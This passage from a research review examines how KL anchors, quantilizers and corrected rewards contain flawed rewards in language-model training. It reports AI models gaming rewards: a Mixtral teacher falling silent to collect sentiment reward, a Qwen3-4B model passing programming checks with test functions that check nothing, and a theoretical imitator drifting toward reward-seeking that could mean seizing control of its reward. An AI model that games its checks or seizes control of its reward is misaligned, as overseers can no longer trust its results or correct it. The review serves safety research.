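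Most experiments on noisy preferences flip only some of the labels, which weakens the reward without reversing it. If people prefer one response 73% of the time and 30% of the labels flip at random, that response still wins 59% of comparisons. If half the labels flip, it wins 50%, and the comparisons contain no information about which response people prefer. *Provably Robust DPO* corrects the DPO loss for random flips and proves an error bound proportional to $1/(1-2\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of labels flipped. The bound is 2.5 times as large at 30% as with clean labels, and 10 times as large at 45%. Since the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, offsetting 45% noise would take 100 times as many.

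*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested ordinary DPO and two robust variants with label-switching noise set to 0, 0.3 and 0.6. All three methods performed worse as the noise increased, so the labels still affected performance despite the anchors.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a result that looks closer to the offline one. Its method gives less weight to pairs whose labels seem unreliable. The paper tested the method by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, some with flipped labels, and comparing it with ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. The reliability-weighted model won 53.4% of comparisons when 10% of its labels were flipped and 55.1% when 30% were. More false labels can't have supplied better information, so part of the advantage may come from gentler training or from chance.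 But most of the labels were still correct, so this flaw is much milder than a random or negated reward.

A DPO model can nevertheless owe much of its quality to its reference model rather than its labels. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* tracked a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model through five epochs of DPO. By the time the model began to overfit, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference ranked wrongly, although the loss had fallen steadily. Most of the model's correct rankings therefore came from the reference.

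Good data can also hide flawed preference labels. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that performance depended mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and less on that of the rejected ones. If even the rejected responses are well written, DPO could produce a good model from unreliable labels, much as offline RL produced a good half-cheetah policy from expert data with negated rewards. Retraining with shuffled labels would test this, and it would be easy because DPO needs no new responses. If the model trained on shuffled labels did nearly as well, the original labels could not have contributed much to performance.

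### Random rewards in mathematics training

The best-known language-model result of this kind comes from online training. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. They replaced the usual reward for correct answers with weaker or meaningless ones and measured accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems.

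| What the reward depended on | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

The meaningless rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Even for Qwen, the gains nearly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition with questions newer than the model. The correct reward had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

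Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often reasons by writing Python code, which it cannot run. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even when the reward was meaningless. The shift to code can explain only part of the gain, because at those accuracies going from 65% to 100% code would add 11.5 points, about half of the gain from random rewards.

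In a revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the shift towards code to clipping, GRPO's limit on how much one update can change a token's probability. Random rewards push each token up as often as down, so without clipping the pushes would cancel on average. But if the limit is 1.2 times the old probability, it stops a token that starts at 0.1 once it reaches 0.12, while it never restrains a token that starts at 0.9, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already tends to do.

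Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the gains but argue that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model completed any problem word for word. The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. On these, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's accuracy, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly reduced its performance.

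The starting scores were also too low. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain came from adapting to a chat format that had hurt the untrained model. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original study, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone improved Qwen's MATH-500 result by 19.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training credited with improving reasoning should outperform simple prompting, such as showing the untrained model a few worked examples or asking it to reason step by step.

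Researchers still disagree about why training on meaningless rewards can improve a model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such rewards lead Qwen to retrieve stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's choices are. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, considers the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping. It also cites evidence that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

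The resemblance to the offline result is therefore limited. Shao and colleagues' models wrote new answers throughout training, so no fixed dataset constrained them. Their useful behaviour came from pretraining, and perhaps from leaked test questions. On clean problems an inverted reward substantially hurt performance, whereas negated rewards often had little effect on a pessimistic robot learner. Both evaluations share a weakness, because a system that already contains good behaviour can improve its score under a reward that carries no information about the task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses this effect, training models on coin-toss rewards to find out how much ability they can reach without feedback on correctness.

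### When a hidden flaw would appear

Li and colleagues regard the robustness mainly as a benefit. Rewards are hard to specify in medicine or robotics, and a learner that tolerates an imprecise reward could still be useful if the records it learns from contain only sound decisions. It might also learn safe behaviour without examples of harm, so no patients would have to be injured to produce them. They suggest choosing the data deliberately, so that staying within the data steers the learner towards the right behaviour.

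Relying on the anchor to compensate for a flawed reward is reasonable when someone has checked the data, because imitating good data can keep the policy's behaviour good even if the reward is wrong. It is risky when developers treat the policy's success as proof that the reward is sound and reuse that reward elsewhere. Adding mediocre behaviour to the data can sharply weaken the anchor's protection. In the half-cheetah results, ATAC with the negated reward scored 93.1 on expert data but 41.0 on a dataset that also contained mediocre behaviour. With the true reward, it scored 94.0 and 91.5. The mediocre records gave the learner other ways to stay within the data, and the wrong reward favoured the worse ones. Collecting more varied data is usually good advice, but it can expose a reward flaw that a narrow dataset concealed.

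Loosening the anchor can do the same. Suppose a flawed reward scores a bad answer 0.3 higher than the alternatives, and the reference policy gives that answer 2% of the time. The optimal KL-penalized policy gives it 3.6% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$, 29% with $\beta = 0.1$ and 89% with $\beta = 0.05$. A developer who tested only the first policy might see nothing wrong, then lower $\beta$ to improve performance and get a model that usually gives the bad answer. A reward that passed tests under a strong anchor needs retesting whenever the anchor gets weaker.

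## Whether an anchor can contain a misspecified reward

More data cannot fix every flaw in a reward. Suppose a confident but false answer has a true value of 0.2. Annotators consistently judge it as worth 0.8, and a reward model fitted to a few of their comparisons scores it 1.1. More comparisons will bring the model's score down towards 0.8, but never to 0.2. The gap of 0.3 between the model and the annotators is estimation error, and the gap of 0.6 between the annotators and the true value is reward misspecification.

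Coverage-based guarantees address only estimation error. The bound for χPO, the chi-squared version of DPO, shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but it measures the policy's shortfall under the reward that produced the labels, even where that reward is wrong. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) likewise distinguish the lack of coverage in offline reinforcement learning from the misspecified rewards they study.

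Part of the coverage argument still applies, because its inequality holds whatever causes the error. Keeping the coverage coefficient low therefore also limits the damage from a misspecified reward, although more data will never remove the error.

### How rare a bad act stays

The safety case for anchoring starts from a trusted policy that almost never does something terrible. If the trained policy stays close to it in KL, the terrible act should stay rare even if the reward favours it. Let $p$ be the act's probability under the trusted policy and $q$ its probability under the trained one. Sorting all responses into terrible and harmless ones cannot increase the KL divergence, so

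$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{trusted}}).$$

The table gives the largest $q$ that this allows. KL is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| KL divergence | Trusted probability of $10^{-6}$ | Trusted probability of $10^{-12}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.3% |

The limit is real but loose, since making the act a million times rarer under the trusted policy lowers it only by a half to two thirds. A KL of $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the act's probability under the trusted policy, removes the limit entirely. In Song and colleagues' summarization tests, the trained models had a KL of 27 to 69 nats from the reference. A KL of 27 nats is enough for a policy to always do something that the reference does once in a hundred billion attempts.

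If the trusted policy gives an act a probability of exactly zero, a finite KL does guarantee that the new policy gives it zero too. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) criticize KL anchors in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, but consider them better than a limit on total variation distance, the amount of probability that has moved. A total variation limit of 0.05 would let a policy give 5% of its probability to an act that the trusted policy never performs.

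### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a stricter way to stay near a trusted policy. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer limits such an agent in three steps.

1. Take a base distribution of actions, such as what people normally do.
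2. Rank these actions by the imperfect reward and keep the best ones until they make up a share $s$ of the base probability.
3. Choose at random among the actions that remain, in proportion to their base probabilities.

With $s = 0.1$, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as before. For any harm $c$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

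The bound holds for any reward, even one that ranks the most harmful actions highest. If people cause a crash once in a million trades, a 0.1-quantilizer causes one at most once in 100,000. Its KL from the base distribution is about 2.3 nats, but a KL limit of 2.3 nats alone would allow a crash in 20% of trades. Capping every probability ratio is therefore much stronger than capping the average log ratio. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar cap, because a response can be chosen only if it is among the $n$ drawn, so its probability is at most $n$ times its base probability.

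The bound is relative to the base distribution, so if normal behaviour already carries a noticeable expected harm, ten times as much may be unacceptable. The factor of ten also holds only for a single choice. An agent that quantilizes each of 100 successive steps separately could make a particular sequence $10^{100}$ times as likely, so it has to rank whole plans rather than individual steps to keep the factor at ten.

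### When the anchor is only an imitation

The reference for a language model is a model trained to imitate people, not a trusted person. Cohen and colleagues show why this matters with an example in which the trusted policy never performs some act, but the imitator performs it 1% of the time. A trained policy that copies the imitator exactly will also perform the act 1% of the time.

- The KL from the trained policy to the imitator is 0, and the KL from the trusted policy to the imitator is $-\log 0.99$, about 0.01.
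- The KL from the trained policy to the trusted policy is infinite, because the trained policy does something that the trusted one never does.

Unlike ordinary distances, KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so two policies that are both close to a third may be far from each other. Imitation learning minimizes the KL from the demonstrator to the imitator, which penalizes the imitator for missing things people do but hardly at all for occasionally doing things they never would. Reinforcement learning can then amplify those extra behaviours. If they make up 1% of what the imitator does, reinforcement learning with a KL budget of 0.1 nats could raise that to about 8%.

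Cohen and colleagues also prove that more demonstrations would not necessarily solve the problem. Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction. This imitator treats every computable program as a possible explanation of the demonstrator's actions, halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length, and updates the weights by how well the programs predict those actions.

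1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrator. Write an altered version that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, then follows a policy with nearly maximal reward.
2. The alteration needs only enough code to describe the event, the reward and a search for a policy that reaches a target value. Call the extra length $\Delta$ bits.
3. The altered program starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. Until the event happens, both make identical predictions, so no demonstration can change that ratio.
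4. The same is true of every program the imitator considers. When the event occurs, at least a share $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight therefore predicts reward-seeking behaviour.
5. A policy that now seeks reward is at most $\Delta$ bits, or about $0.69\Delta$ nats, from the imitator.

If $\Delta$ were 30 bits, a budget of 21 nats would allow nearly optimal reward-seeking for the rest of the agent's life, however safe the demonstrator had been. More demonstrations help only when simple events happen for the first time during them, because those events are then no longer unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

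The result matters for safety only if nearly maximal reward requires dangerous behaviour, such as seizing control of the reward itself, a premise Cohen and colleagues take from earlier work. The theorem shows that suitable policies exist, but not that training would find them, and no computer can run the imitator it describes. They justify using this imitator by arguing that Solomonoff induction represents very careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about better imitators in general. Real networks might generalize in ways that give such altered programs far less or far more weight.

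### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for part of this mechanism in a language model. Mixtral-8x7B, trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines in a conversation with a teacher. A second copy, trained by reinforcement learning, wrote the teacher's lines. It earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, based on how positive a sentiment model scored the reply to be. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens. The researchers built a hard limit into the policy instead of using a penalty, so its total KL from the original Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

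An empty student reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. With 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing, the student also said nothing, and the neutral rewards accumulated. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several silences, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it was silent less consistently.

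GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat policy's 84.7%. It preferred the 10-nat policy to the 20-nat one in 82.3% of comparisons. Longer conversations with the same total KL budget had at least as large a share of empty replies, despite a lower KL per token. A policy's behaviour can therefore change completely even when its average KL per token is small.

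The experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning can pick up a simple pattern from an imitator and sustain it with little KL divergence. It is weaker evidence that imitation was to blame. A KL budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something its reference does in only one of 22,000 conversations, so even a perfect anchor might have allowed some odd behaviour. Cohen and colleagues reply that real teachers probably fall silent in this way even less often, in which case the policy was further from people than from Mixtral. They could not measure this directly. The experiment also did not test whether nearly optimal policies are generally simple, because silence is simple for reasons peculiar to this reward.

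### An imitator that asks for help

Their proposed remedy changes the anchor but keeps the KL limit. The imitator maintains a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose two models give three actions probabilities of (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The lowest values are 0.6, 0.2 and 0, which sum to 0.8. With the remaining probability of 0.2, the imitator asks a person what to do. PEPO, Barla and colleagues' method for preference data, also takes a minimum across models, but it rescales the result to sum to one instead of treating the missing probability as a signal of uncertainty.

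If the true demonstrator is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. Any policy within a given KL of the imitator is then at least as close to the demonstrator, which ordinary imitation doesn't guarantee. The set provably keeps the demonstrator with high probability when the threshold for dropping a model is low enough. Requests for help also provably become rarer, in the sense that the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite.

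Nobody knows how to build this imitator at a practical scale. A group of neural networks could stand in for the set of models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend that where catastrophe is possible, because all the networks might miss the same possibility. The anchor would also discourage an agent from acting on its best ideas if no person would have had them.

### Rewards with extreme errors

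A KL penalty can fail even when the reference is the trusted policy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the measured reward as true utility plus an error. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a value above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then get a huge measured reward by giving responses with extremely large errors only slightly more often than the reference does.

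For example, suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ under the reference. A new policy raises that probability to $10/t$ and otherwise behaves as before. Its average measured reward rises by about 10 or more, while its true utility hardly changes. The last column gives the KL divergence from the reference for the same change when the error has a light tail, exceeding $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$.

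| $t$ | Reference probability | New probability | KL | Coverage coefficient | KL with a light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 1% | 0.15 | $10^5$ | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | $10^{-12}$ | 0.1% | 0.02 | $10^6$ | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | $10^8$ | 10 |

When the error has a heavy tail, the KL divergence needed to reach the target of 10 approaches zero as the policy relies on rarer and more extreme errors. The same is true of any other target, so no KL limit above zero bounds the measured reward.

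Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They used a model based on Pythia 1.4B to score 30,000 random token sequences, and Starling 7B to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Both sets of scores looked roughly normal, which is light-tailed, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.03 and add 13.35 nats of KL divergence. They searched only a tiny part of the space, but found no errors nearly as extreme as the theorem requires. The problem also can't occur if rewards are bounded.

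A KL penalty may not protect true utility even when the reward's error is light-tailed, because its effect also depends on how the error varies with response quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty raises true utility indefinitely if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit. But Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall, which suggests that errors in real reward models depend on the quality of the response. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of utility and varies only for mediocre responses. Selecting for very high measured rewards then picks mediocre responses whose errors happen to be large and positive.

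The coverage column rises while the KL falls, which suggests a different penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Rényi divergences, which weight large probability ratios more heavily as their order increases. Order 1 is KL, and order 2 is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient. The paper proves that for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed limit on a divergence of order above 1 also limits the gain in measured reward. This doesn't ensure that the true reward improves.

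Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO. Because ordinary reward models look light-tailed, they made the tails heavy by raising scores to powers as high as 10. An eighth power, for example, turns a score of 2 into 256 and a score of 3 into 6,561. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while higher-order penalties gave steadier results. However, they gave every divergence the same weight, and a Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises. Higher orders therefore penalized the same policy at least as much, so some of their advantage may come simply from a stronger penalty.

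### Penalties on where a policy goes

Laidlaw and colleagues offer a guarantee designed for misspecified rewards. They assume that the flawed reward has a correlation $r$ with the true one on the reference policy's behaviour, and they say that reward hacking occurs when optimizing it leaves the true reward below the reference's. Let $g$ be the policy's gain in flawed reward over the reference, in standard deviations. Its gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

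$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,(C^\pi - 1)}\right),$$

where $C^\pi$ is the coverage coefficient over the states and actions that the policy visits. With $r = 0.8$, $C^\pi = 2$ and $g = 0.9$, the guaranteed gain is 0.38. With $r = 0.4$ it is slightly negative, so the policy might be worse than the reference. Developers cannot compute $r$ without knowing the true reward, and no amount of ordinary training data reveals it.

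The bound requires a chi-squared penalty on an occupancy measure, which records how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. Laidlaw and colleagues compared this penalty with penalties on the choice of action alone. In a traffic simulator, the flawed reward was average speed, which a policy could raise by blocking the on-ramps to a motorway. In a simulation of diabetes care, the flawed reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. In the language-model test, a small reward model served as the flawed reward and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives true rewards, where higher is better.

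| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic control | Diabetes care (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions |

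Every penalty prevented the worst results. Whether the penalty compared actions or the states they led to mattered more than which divergence it used. In diabetes care, giving slightly too little insulin at each step barely changes the choice of action but moves the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. A chat model's response counts as a single action, so the two kinds of penalty are the same there, and chi-squared's lead over KL was smaller than the variation between KL runs. The gap could widen for agents that act over many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues report each penalty at the strength that scored best on the true reward, which a developer with a misspecified reward would not have.

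*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) sharpens the guarantee by finding the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. In the example with $r = 0.8$, the new bound guarantees a gain of 0.46 instead of 0.38. Their method had better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' in five environments. However, the correlation does not constrain the true reward where the reference policy never goes, so the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad.

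Such penalties can also reduce performance. In the environments tested in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), they often failed to prevent reward hacking while still letting the agent learn the best policy. The paper's method instead screens individual training updates by forecasting their effects, and needs no trusted reference.

### Cheating on programming tests

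Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested KL penalties on a reward that a language model could exploit. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that also accepted a test function written by the model, even one that checked nothing. They measured accuracy with a separate set of genuine tests. The table shows results under the system prompt used in training, with the spread across runs.

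| Training | Correct solutions | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% |
| No penalty | 45.4% ± 6.3 | 49.8% ± 7.8 |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% ± 1.8 | 0% |
| KL penalty under the default prompt | 44.2% ± 3.8 | 0.2% ± 0.4 |

The original model never cheated, and neither did the model trained with the ordinary penalty, as the safety case predicts. But the penalty also removed much of the gain in accuracy. The variant in the last row compares the model with its original only on responses written without the system prompt, so the model is freer to change under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that discouraging the exploit in one context makes it rarer in others, so training has fewer chances to find and reinforce it. The accuracy figures overlap too much to rank the methods reliably, but the difference in cheating is clear. Without a penalty, the model cheated 53.6%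 of the time even when a system prompt forbade it.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies the penalty to the model's predictions of the prompt's tokens. On three tasks, the model cheated less than 3% of the time, compared with up to 100% under standard training. The penalty doesn't limit how likely a response becomes, so it can't be working by keeping rare responses rare. It may work by changing what the model learns, in which case its success on these tasks doesn't guarantee success on others.

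Whether a KL penalty helps also depends on the reward model. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the penalty greatly improved policies trained on an ordinary reward model but made them worse when the reward model was already pessimistic. A pessimistic model guards against estimation error by itself, so the penalty mainly limited how much the policy could improve. This result doesn't cover a reward that is wrong even where data are plentiful.

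### Correcting the reward where it will be used

An alternative to containing a flawed reward is to correct it with a small number of trustworthy labels. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ask which outputs experts should label when an automatic judge supplies the reward. In their theoretical example, the original model produces one of $K$ bad outputs with total probability $\epsilon$, and the judge overrates all of them. If $K = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, about half of the bad outputs would still have no label after experts had labelled 70,000 samples from the original model, and strong optimization against the judge would find them.

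Dandapanthula and colleagues instead draw samples from an "envelope", a distribution that favours outputs that would become likely if the model were trained with some plausible corrected version of the judge. About 1,500 labels then cover every bad output with 95% probability. In experiments on clinical note writing and sycophancy, reward hacking persisted when the labels were on the original model's outputs but decreased when they were on envelope samples.

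Expert labels turn misspecification into estimation error, which more data can reduce, but only if the experts can recognize bad outputs. The same limitation affects the choice of anchor. *MONA* (2025) points out that developers can hardly judge how strong a KL penalty should be if their overseers cannot detect the reward hacking it is supposed to prevent.
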